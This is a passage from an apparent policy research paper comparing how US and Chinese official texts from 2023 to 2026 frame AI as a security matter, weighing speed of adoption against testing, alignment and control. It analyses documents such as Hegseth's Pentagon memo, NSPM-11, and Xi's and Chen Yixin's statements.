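Their own findings give less support for an emergency. They judged that the United States led the world in AI models and total computing power, and that it and its partners had an advantage in advanced chips. They described Chinese work on military uses such as drones and data processing, but their key findings on AI do not mention a Chinese project to build AGI. The recommendation to race also contains no provision for testing the resulting AI systems, although in the next recommendation they object that cheap parcels from China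 enter the country with "less rigorous regulatory inspection".

An Axios (2025) interviewer asked two of the commissioners in February 2025 how they had factored in the possibility that humans might lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme, replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them. His colleague Randall Schriver, asked about regulation, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

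An interviewer asked Kuiken whether anyone would control the system, and he answered by saying which government he would prefer to have it. His preference is reasonable if some government will be in control, but if none will, it matters much less which country built the system. In the model's terms, the interviewer asked about P, the added chance of a catastrophe, and Kuiken answered with R, the harm from losing to the rival.

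Kuiken also told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This makes the threat very hard to disprove, because a lack of evidence for a Chinese lead becomes a reason to suspect that the agencies have missed something. The same attitude might be sensible towards any danger that could arrive without warning, including losing control of AGI, but Kuiken was content to leave that danger for later conversations.

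The commission could only advise, so its report is evidence of a securitizing move and not of what Congress accepted.

### The race for dominance

In July 2025 the Trump White House published a general plan for AI, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarises the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

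Trump wanted to protect America's dominant position, but a country can lose its dominance and survive, as Britain did. Computer Weekly notes that his AI plan compares the contest to the race to the Moon, which the Soviet Union lost while remaining a superpower. The Copenhagen School defines securitization as presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so by that definition the plan's language is about competition, even though it includes the words "national security imperative".

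American official language on AI could still affect how much risk officials accept. If they take unchallenged dominance as their reference point, they will see even a tie with China as a loss worth taking risks to avoid.

Despite its title, the plan also addressed the dangers of AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

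On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order on using AI for scientific research that made a more dramatic comparison. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a race for "global technology dominance" that requires a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order's measures are much less dramatic. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform for one of the challenges. Other officials were to arrange fellowships, prize competitions and university partnerships, and look for chances to collaborate with scientists abroad.

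The order waives no safety rules and adds no secrecy beyond the usual protection of classified and commercial data. In seven places, it makes work subject to congressional appropriations, whereas the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid its budget from most of Congress. The commission's proposal made the same wartime comparison a year earlier, but unlike that proposal, the Genesis Mission has a broad scientific purpose, ranging from fusion energy to new materials, and the order does not mention AGI.

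### The Pentagon's memo of January 2026

The boldest official language about risk comes from a six-page memo that Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, sets out a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first". He describes military AI as a race that will last for "the foreseeable future", without naming any country as the opponent.

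The memo sets up seven projects, each with a single leader who reports monthly and must show a first result within six months. One project would give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help with battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning everything up to an attack on a target. A third would turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Officials would review the budgets of military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI, giving commanders a reason to use it whether or not it helped.

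Hegseth then says officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He also wants them to approach "risk tradeoffs" and other "subjective questions" as though the country were at war. The word "risk" occurs three times in the memo, each time as part of an argument for speed. A researcher who counted words could easily score these passages as risk-based language.

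The instruction to act as if at war is a very pure form of emergency framing, because it calls for wartime judgement even though its wording implies that the country is not at war. A wartime commander may field an untested weapon because soldiers will die without it this month, but in peacetime another month of testing usually does much less harm. Officials who follow the instruction literally will use a wartime value of R in peacetime and accept more risk than their situation justifies.

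Hegseth would presumably answer that the peace is misleading. In the speech launching the strategy, published as the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he complained that the Pentagon was running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". An army that waits for war before learning to use a new technology may learn too late, which is a good reason to practise with AI now but not to rely on it in combat before anyone has tested it.

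He also set no limit beyond which imperfect alignment would be too dangerous. Under the memo's rule, slowness is worse for every project. He may well be right about most of what the Pentagon does with AI. Delaying a chatbot that summarises supply reports by a year, for example, could easily do more harm than the chatbot's mistakes. But mistakes by an agent that helps to choose targets could be much more serious, and the memo applies the same rule to both.

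### The board and the thirty days

Hegseth backed up the language with two measures. The first was a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". These are the Pentagon's own rules, including many of its procedures for testing, certifying and approving software. The board could not waive requirements set by Congress, such as operational tests of major weapons before full production. It could send other obstacles to higher officials for a quick decision.

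Hegseth's memo doesn't make clear whether he wanted fewer tests or faster ones. He told officials to remove "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, among other things. Removing blockers to hiring means making hiring easier, so he may have meant removing whatever delays testing, such as a long queue for a test site. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that the earlier items, including testing, also inhibit it. Under either reading, the board could waive a test, and the memo doesn't require it to estimate the added danger or publish its decisions.

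Hegseth created a board to remove barriers and named it for that purpose. Biden also allowed waivers in his memorandum, but he told agencies to balance the safeguards against the mission. Bureaucracies do accumulate pointless rules, and a board that removed duplicate paperwork might leave more time for useful tests.

The second measure was a deadline for deploying new models. Hegseth wanted vendors to deliver their models so that the Pentagon could deploy the latest ones within 30 days of public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". NSM-25 had given the Energy Department up to 30 days just for its initial nuclear tests of a single model. The two periods could overlap, because a company can hand over a model before releasing it. But a month leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves on military tasks, and the work has to start again with each release.

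Newer models are not always more dangerous than the ones they replace. They may follow instructions more reliably or have fewer known security faults, and a military that kept old software for years would run risks too. The public would already be using these models, so the deadline only adds access to classified networks and military data and, in some projects, a role in decisions about the use of force.

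Hegseth's manner may matter as much as the rules. He warned officials who got in the way, "You can work somewhere else." Lopez's news story for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes this part of the strategy as "eliminating naysayers". This is the pressure on doubters assumed in the earlier model, applied in public by the head of the department. He did not need to persuade his staff that the threat was existential, because he could give them orders.

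The strategy's main measure of success is how fast the Pentagon adopts AI, but Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions and for benchmarks of models' accuracy. A writer in Inkstick, a foreign policy outlet, therefore goes too far in claiming that the strategy measures success "not by reliability or performance". However, none of these measures would necessarily detect a rare and disastrous failure.

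### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth never defined "alignment". AI researchers normally use the word to mean that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. On that reading, he told the Pentagon to field systems that might pursue the wrong goals, because fielding them late would be worse, which is a striking position on AI risk for a senior official to take.

In an office, though, "alignment" often means agreement among departments before anyone acts, so "imperfect alignment" could mean that a project goes ahead before every office has agreed to it. Several details support this reading. The sentence appears in a passage about adoption rates and how quickly the organisation learns. The memo uses related words twice elsewhere, both times to describe policies that fit together. In the speech, Hegseth made the same point immediately after complaining about "staffing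 and committee cycles measured in months and years", and later he abolished several councils for meeting without deciding anything.

Alignment might also refer to the values that companies train into their models. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth bans models with ideological "tuning" and demands models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. In the speech, he redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law, and promised that it would not be "woke". Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, objects that the rule on objectivity "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning", and asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. This reading of "alignment" fits the sentence less well, because Hegseth treats political tuning as a fault to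 remove rather than a risk worth taking.

The meaning of "alignment" that concerns offices best fits the surrounding text, which most quotations of the sentence leave out. But Hegseth was writing a strategy for AI, and many of the people who carry it out are engineers who know the technical meaning. An official who wanted to field a model that sometimes failed to follow its instructions could cite the sentence in good faith. The instruction to judge trade-offs as if at war probably matters more to how much risk officials accept, because it applies whatever "alignment" means.

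The memo governs how the Pentagon buys and uses AI. It doesn't regulate how companies train their most capable models or waive any of the tests companies run on those models, so Hegseth's board would play no part in a company losing control of a model during training. The more direct dangers are military ones, such as a strike on the wrong target, a leak of secrets or a faulty warning that escalates a crisis. The memo also affects companies indirectly, because the Pentagon is a valuable customer and now prefers suppliers who deliver quickly and accept "any lawful use" of their models. That preference lay behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

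### A presidential memorandum on speed and control

Five months later Trump signed a directive that covers intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, replaced Biden's NSM-25. Trump complained that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", again without naming a country.

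He set out four principles: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means making the most advanced models available "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology where possible. Assurance means that every system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies must test it rigorously. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

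The definitions are more precise than anything in Hegseth's memo. A robust system keeps performing in conditions its makers didn't intend. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is quite close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all of these, and ordered standard testing methods, a joint strategy for managing AI risk and plans for a test range.

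So Trump required steerability, which Hegseth, on the technical reading of his memo, had told officials not to wait for. Trump also ordered agencies to bring their policies into line with the new memorandum, but he neither mentioned nor revoked Hegseth's memo. An official could try to follow both by fielding a model quickly and improving its steerability later.

Outside experts disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports both the push for speed and an effort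 to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation.

Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, gives the most favourable reading of Trump's memorandum on AI and national security. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, he argues that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". The government depends on models it did not build, so it needs its own means of checking them. Under Biden, a civilian institute ran voluntary tests. Nguyen describes the new approach as bringing testing inside the security agencies and making assurance a condition of contracts.

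A contract can bind a supplier more firmly than a voluntary test can. But agencies under orders to adopt AI quickly will now judge whether it is ready, and outsiders will see less of the results. The timetable also favours speed. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so they could bring in new models rapidly, and the same 120 days to submit testing methods for review. Nguyen himself writes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, yet on this timetable agencies could be buying models before anyone had approved the standard tests.

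Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy in Biden's Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" between Biden and Trump. Both presidents wanted humans in the chain of command to remain responsible for what AI does. Horowitz mainly doubts whether the Trump administration can be trusted with such a system, which works only if the people running it respect institutional checks. He thinks the administration has spent its term acting as if executive power had no limits.

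Horowitz is right about human responsibility, but besides assigning it, Biden's memorandum listed nine risks, required a category of prohibited uses and provided for pre-release tests by a civilian institute. Trump's text has none of these provisions, but it orders a new governance policy within 90 days, which could restore some of them.

One of the new safeguards could also reduce safety. It requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so "controllable" here means controllable by the government. The government has good reason to fear that a supplier might switch off a system during an operation. But the supplier may also be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, and it would then need the government's approval to intervene.

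### Trump's remarks in autumn 2026

Trump's comments changed over the next few months. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early October he had created a task force on AI. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

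In September, Trump rejected the idea that AI itself threatens humanity. In November, he accepted that there was something to manage, but made caution depend on the American lead. This position resembles Amodei's in form, though Amodei wants far stronger rules. Trump did not say how far behind is too far or which rules count as robust. Within ten weeks, he had denied the danger, accepted guardrails and rejected strong regulation, so any single quotation would be a poor guide to how much risk his government accepts.

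### Emergency or competition

The table compares the official texts on roughly the three points of the stricter 1998 definition of securitization: an existential threat, emergency action and broken rules.

| Text | What the country could lose | Urgency | Effect on existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Its technological edge, with harm to rights and democracy | "Responsible speed" | New safeguards, with waivers |
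| China commission, 2024 | Economic and military leadership | A race to AGI | AI orders go ahead of others |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Global dominance | A race like the one to the Moon | Ordinary policy changes |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Global dominance | Comparable to the Manhattan Project | Almost none |
| Pentagon memo, 2026 | Military dominance in AI | As if at war | A board can waive internal rules |
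| NSPM-11, 2026 | Technical superiority over adversaries | "Without delay" | Fewer barriers, new testing duties |

None of these texts claims that the United States would cease to exist if it fell behind in AI, so by the strict test, American official language is mostly about competition, often with wartime comparisons. The commission's report comes closer to a securitizing move because it combines a named rival, a decisive race and an exceptional claim on industry. Hegseth's memo most clearly frames AI as an emergency. In it, he was vague about what would happen if the country lost, but he asked for wartime judgement and created a way around the rules.

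Hegseth was also unusually candid. Sullivan argued that safety brings speed, and Nguyen reads Trump's June memorandum as demanding both. Hegseth acknowledged that officials sometimes have to choose between them, and he told them to prefer speed. His memo is more alarming than the others but also easier to argue with, because one can ask whether his claim is true of a particular system.

American officials almost never present humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected. Biden worried about human rights and democratic norms worldwide, and his tests covered models that might act maliciously on their own, but he presented this as a risk for agencies to manage. In the later texts, officials describe AI that escapes control mainly as a technical fault in a government system. Officials who write about AI in this way may set C, the harm from an AI catastrophe, equal to the harm from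 a failed mission.

Talk of competition can lead governments to accept more risk even when nobody claims that survival is at stake, and its effect may last longer. Aschenbrenner's plan required the United States to slow down for safety once it had a comfortable lead. A government that wants "unchallenged" dominance, or expects to race for "the foreseeable future", has not set a point at which its lead would be large enough to slow down.

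## Chinese official language on AI since 2023

China's central government was describing AI as a security matter before ChatGPT existed, largely for domestic purposes. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that Beijing was using security language to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Two old worries encouraged this language: that China would again fall behind foreign powers in technology, and that the Communist Party could lose its hold on the country, a concern scholars call regime security. Rivalry between the great powers added to both worries.

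Chinese leaders depend on mayors and provincial governors to find land and subsidies for building data centres and training models, and on companies to put up money. These officials and companies therefore count as an audience by Wertman and Kaunert's test, even though no Chinese legislature could have stopped an AI programme as the American Senate stopped Total Information Awareness. Because the officials and companies never vote on a securitizing move, evidence that they accepted it would be in budgets and business plans.

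Zeng also thought the strategy could backfire. Security talk persuades people at home, but it can make an industry inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt Chinese AI companies and China's hopes of leading the field.

*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) traces Chinese AI policy from the national AI plan of 2017. The plan directed local governments to build AI industries and industrial parks, with little coordination from above. Local officials competed with each other and cared more about growth than about national security. One result was a shortfall in chips. The government wanted China to meet 70% of its own needs by 2025, but it met an estimated 30% in 2024. According to Bartley, this loose system worked only while China could buy foreign technology. American export bans then pushed Beijing to take closer control from 2022, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly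 criticised local officials for reckless, duplicated investment.

The timing fits this explanation less well than Bartley suggests. The two documents cited as signs of tighter coordination date from July 2021 and August 2022, before the main American controls on AI chips in October 2022. Earlier American restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei may have influenced them. A government might also cut wasteful local spending for reasons unrelated to security. Bartley uses "securitisation" to mean central control of strategic industries, and doesn't show that anyone accepted this control because of arguments about survival.

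### Two fears about ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) argues that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed Chinese leaders for two reasons. China seemed to be losing ground to the United States, and a machine that could write fluently about anything threatened the Party's control of ideas. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI while developing its own. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then made Americans anxious too. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to make itself safer make the other feel less safe.

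The two fears favor different policies, as the rules of 2023 show. A draft in April would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version in July instead asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that they did not offer to the Chinese public. It kept the ban on content that incites people to subvert state power.

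*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has alternated between prioritizing control and prioritizing growth since 2017, depending on how leaders see the country's technological and economic position. The softer rules of July 2023 fit that pattern, since China was clearly behind at the time. A government that relaxes its rules because it feels it is losing is accepting more risk, much as the earlier model predicts. But the rule China relaxed concerned false statements, which have little to do with catastrophe.

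### Words that serve both speed and control

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A translator has to decide whether an official wants to protect people from a faulty machine or the state from its enemies, and the official may have meant both. Even the state news agency Xinhua varies its translation. In its English text of Xi's (2026) Shanghai speech, AI should be "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. A word count like that of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would be harder to interpret in Chinese, because officials can use the same word when discussing enemies and engineering faults.

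Officials usually pair *anquan* (security or safety) with development. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, calls "coordinating development and security" a major principle of Party rule. He adds that the Party has made it a required principle for the five-year plan that began that year. The principle requires officials to pursue both aims but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

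A defender of China's official language on AI would say that development and safety often don't conflict. Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (roughly, "using cybersecurity law to escort the healthy development of AI"), argues that strict rules do not automatically bring safety and loose rules do not automatically bring danger, so regulators have to keep adjusting. Zou, a law professor in Beijing, wrote the essay for a national newspaper, and the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* republished it. The essay cites the Cybersecurity Law, among other examples. The law's amended version, which took effect on January 1, 2026, commits the state in a single sentence to supporting AI research, building computing power, improving ethical rules, monitoring risks and promoting the use of AI.

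Another stock phrase, *xinxing juguo tizhi*, means roughly "new whole-of-nation system". The old system concentrated people and money on projects such as China's first nuclear weapons. Under the new one, the government supplies resources and organisation but relies on the market to deliver the breakthroughs, according to independent researcher Kristy Loke in Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford's DigiChina project. The phrase is the nearest Chinese equivalent to American talk of a Manhattan Project, though Chinese officials present the system as a normal way to run technology policy, not an emergency measure.

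"Controllable" also has two meanings. In the phrase *zizhu kekong*, it means foreigners can't cut off the supply, as DigiChina's editor notes. Elsewhere, it means people can keep an AI system under control. A Chinese-made chip is controllable in the first sense even if it runs a model that nobody can control.

| Phrase | How it supports faster development | How it supports tighter control |
|---|---|---|
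| Security or safety (*anquan*) | Relying on American chips is insecure, so China must make its own | AI can spread hostile propaganda and leak secrets, so the state must supervise it |
| Controllable | Free from foreign suppliers | Under human command |
| Coordinating development and security | Rules should not smother useful products | Growth must respect a minimum of safety |
| Whole-of-nation system | Money and talent go to chips and software | Beijing directs local governments and companies more closely |

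Chinese official language on AI belongs to a broader doctrine, the "overall national security outlook", which Xi proposed in 2014. Chen called for greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions in a *Qiushi* article on the doctrine's tenth anniversary, *全面贯彻总体国家安全观* ("fully implement the overall national security outlook"). Bartley notes that the doctrine covers culture, society, the polar regions and the deep sea as well as politics and territory. Because officials treat so many things as security matters, adding AI to the list is weak evidence of how urgent they think it is.

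### The public texts of 2023 to 2025

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, first responded to the new chatbots in April 2023. In a single sentence of the official summary of its meeting, it asked officials to take the development of artificial general intelligence seriously and to take care to prevent risks.

On May 30, 2023, Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. He warned that security problems had become much more complex and severe, and told officials to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios. He applied this emergency framing to the country's whole situation, and the published summary mentioned AI only in a clause on the need for better governance of it and online data. The Center for AI Safety happened to publish its statement on the risk of extinction from AI the same day.

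The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, was aimed at foreign readers. It presented AI as a concern for all of humanity, called on governments to keep it under human control, and proposed testing systems according to their level of risk. It also objected to exclusive blocs and technological barriers that stop other countries from developing AI. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before the announcement. The text thus combined a macrosecuritizing appeal, in mild, risk-based language, with a complaint about American policy.

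In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted several hundred reforms at its Third Plenum. One was to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", as the specialists Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou quote it in the DigiChina forum. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near disaster response, food and drugs, and biological hazards. This placement suggests that the Committee saw a danger to manage through regulation, though its decision did not define the danger or name anyone who caused it.

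The fullest statement came on April 25, 2025, at a Politburo study session, where leaders listen to an expert and then to Xi Jinping. Xinhua's summary, translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports Xi's speech in six paragraphs, most of them about development. Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI, master advanced chips and basic software, and use AI to speed up every field of science. In the one paragraph about danger, he said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for faster lawmaking and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

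Xi did not name a rival or describe any risks. The main threat to China in the summary is its own shortcomings, which he said it had to face head-on. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the forum, thinks Chinese leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and sums up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". He may be right, but the word "existential" is his. Loke reads the same summary as showing that China expects to compete by using AI across the economy rather than by racing to build artificial general intelligence. The Wire China also finds that China does not appear to be in such a race. A third contributor, Johanna Costigan, thinks officials would tacitly welcome a very general AI if it were useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

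The disagreement matters because the two strategies carry different risks. A country that puts imperfect AI into hospitals, factories and city governments will have accidents, but most will be local. A country racing to build a system more capable than people takes a bigger risk. American officials who assume China is taking that risk will overestimate R, the harm from falling behind, or Q, the benefit of their own haste.

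In November 2025 the Politburo held another session, on governing the internet. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central* (2025) reports that Xi called online governance a matter of national security and told platforms to spread "positive energy". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the summary, concludes that Xi sees AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. This complicates Zeng's account of ChatGPT as a danger to the regime. Censors who feared ChatGPT in 2023 may have seen such tools as more useful once Chinese companies made their own versions under Chinese rules.

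### The texts of 2026

On January 20, 2026, Xi spoke to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. The first official report, Xinhua's *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026), presented the session as a meeting about the economy. Four days later, according to the research firm Trivium China, Xinhua disclosed that the balance between developing AI and containing its security risks had been a prominent topic. Tom's Hardware (2026), citing a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and wanted faster progress on domestic technology. As with the Politburo sessions, outsiders learned only what state media chose to release about the speech.

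Xi made the strongest statement about control on July 17, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. To keep AI "always under human control", he asked governments for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list as in April 2025. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, an obvious reference to American export controls. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, saw Xi's attendance as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's foreign strategy.

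Chinese reports of the speech emphasize another of Xi's points. Xinhua's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), whose title compares AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, reports him saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He thus treated speed as a reason for more caution, but he did not say what losing control would look like, how much risk would be too much, or who would stop AI development.

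A second Xinhua commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control"), argues that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting shackles on it, and cites the Cybersecurity Law as evidence that China acts on its words. Zou explains that under this law, a network operator whose neglect causes especially grave harm faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). That fine might deter a careless small company, but it is nearly irrelevant to tail risk, because the harm from a catastrophe could be many thousands of times larger.

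### What the spy chief fears

Chen Yixin has written about digital dangers in the internet regulator's official magazine in September of at least three different years. The articles are useful for comparison because they have the same author and audience.

In 2023, China's security minister, Chen, listed AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate what people think, as a danger alongside cyberattacks, leaks and disinformation (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). He considered online rumours the most common hazard. Later that year, his ministry warned that AI might fundamentally change the national security landscape in the near future (Cai, *South China Morning Post*). In 2025, Chen called foreign suppression of China's technology industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity (Jiang, *Security minister warns of growing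 cyberthreats*).

By September 13, 2026, AI was the whole subject. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the essay, gives six risks:

- hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts against the Party's rule;
- AI finds software flaws and automates cyberattacks;
- foreign spies gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users hand secrets to foreign chatbots;
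- certain countries use export controls to monopolise the technology;
- opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility unsettle society; and
- AI transforms warfare.

Chen says the propaganda directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. Party doctrine puts political security first, which means above all keeping the Party in power. This is closer to a claim about survival than almost anything in the American texts, but the referent object is a regime.

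The list also shows that one account of danger can justify opposite policies. Fear of propaganda and leaks supports stricter rules for AI products, while fear of export controls and AI-guided armies supports building more AI sooner. Fear of cyberattacks supports both, since a country can protect itself by restricting dangerous models or by having better ones. Chen seems untroubled by this tension. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he calls AI a new arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers" and wants innovation as the main driving force, with security as the baseline.

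None of the six headings in Chen's list is about an AI system escaping human control. Puel (2026) concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI") that the Party worries mainly about keeping political control, and that Chinese leaders, unlike American executives, have kept quiet about runaway AI. That is a fair reading of Chen's list, but it leaves out what Xi had said about loss of control two months earlier.

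American models may be changing this. Chen says two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which AI attacks and defends against AI. Around the same time, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, an app that much of daily life in China depends on. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that such hacking ability has changed how Beijing sees AI's dangers, and that agents acting without oversight would rank very high among its worries.

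China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a system for preventing and controlling AI risks soon, because technology is developing faster than the law. He is not proposing a slowdown, which company leaders in the United States had just called for. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed that idea as it issued its own warnings.

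The warnings may still have been sincere. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is behind has more reason to refuse a pause than a state that is level with its rival and fears AI just as much. Amodei, who made the most prominent call for a pause, also wanted tighter chip controls against China. Beijing could see that combination much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

The newest official commentary, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development", December 1, 2026), takes the same position, describing safety and control as increasingly a precondition for good development. That phrase can justify a real limit on development, or it can mean only that a well-run industry grows faster, as Jake Sullivan told American officers about railways.

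Official texts also repeat a good deal of earlier language, so a researcher who reads only the latest one could mistake an old concern for a new one. In June the same newspaper called AI a key variable for national security and quoted Xi on the need to assess its potential risks (*以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, "high-level security to escort high-quality AI development"), a sentence he first used in 2018. Helen Toner of Georgetown found the 2025 Politburo summary notable mainly for how little it differed from earlier ones, with no mention of large language models or superintelligence.

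### Has China put speed first?

No Chinese text described here states outright that speed matters more than safety. In Xi's metaphor, the horse should run both fast and steadily, and Chen pairs his baseline with a call for innovation. Hegseth came closest to such a statement on the American side when he told Pentagon staff in a memo that slowness was riskier than imperfect alignment.

This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials who have to "coordinate" development and security can hardly say publicly that one takes priority. American presidents also prefer to promise both. Chinese officials can still favor one in practice, for example by giving one ministry a deadline while asking the other only to set up a study group.

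The documents that would settle the matter are also not public. Hegseth's memo to his own department is public, but the Chinese military does not publish comparable orders on how much testing an AI weapon needs or who may waive it. The Central National Security Commission releases about a page on its meetings, and Xinhua's summaries of Xi's speeches leave out most of what he said. Suppose there were a 50% chance that a Chinese equivalent of Hegseth's memo exists, and a 10% chance that it would become public if it did. (Both numbers are made up.) Not having seen one should lower the estimate that it exists only to about 47%.

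Chinese strategists' publications offer some evidence of military thinking. Zeng (2025) finds that, on military AI, these strategists admire American leadership and talk more about catching up than about overtaking. They treat the American armed forces as a model for ideas, policies and practices. If so, China could imitate an American decision to tolerate less reliable AI, even without any new sense of threat. Zeng's article appeared before Hegseth's memo, so it can't show whether this has happened.

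The US and Chinese governments also measure loss from different starting points. American officials want to keep a lead, so they may see a tie as a defeat. Chinese officials talk about closing gaps and getting around foreign barriers, so a tie would be a gain for them. Prospect theory would then predict that the US will take more risks than China. That prediction would change if Chinese leaders came to think that export controls were about to shut them out permanently.

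Xi, like Trump and Hegseth, usually leaves the rival unnamed. The two governments differ more in what they want to protect. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo, 2026) compared the language of AI securitization in the United States, the European Union and China, and concluded that they fail to coordinate because they lack a shared "reference object", rather than because their values differ. The official texts partly support this. Washington mainly worries about losing its lead, while China's Ministry of State Security mainly worries about a weakened Party. An agreement to protect either would have little appeal for the other side. Cyberattacks by uncontrolled agents look like a more promising subject for agreement, since they would threaten both.

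### Belief or diplomacy

Scholars who follow Chinese AI policy disagree about how seriously to take the language of safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in the DigiChina forum, called Xi's remark about unprecedented risks his most direct acknowledgement of the problem so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. Wagner and Zhou, of the consultancy Concordia AI, noted that the summary of Xi's remarks gave safety a paragraph, when such summaries usually give it a sentence or two. They still thought Xi had given existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction.

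Singer also pointed out that Xi had called AI a public good, a term from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In that statement, scientists worried about AI had called AI *safety* a global public good, which supports sharing research on how to prevent disasters. Xi used the term for AI itself, which supports sharing the technology. The shared term would be a more encouraging sign if Xi had also been referring to safety.

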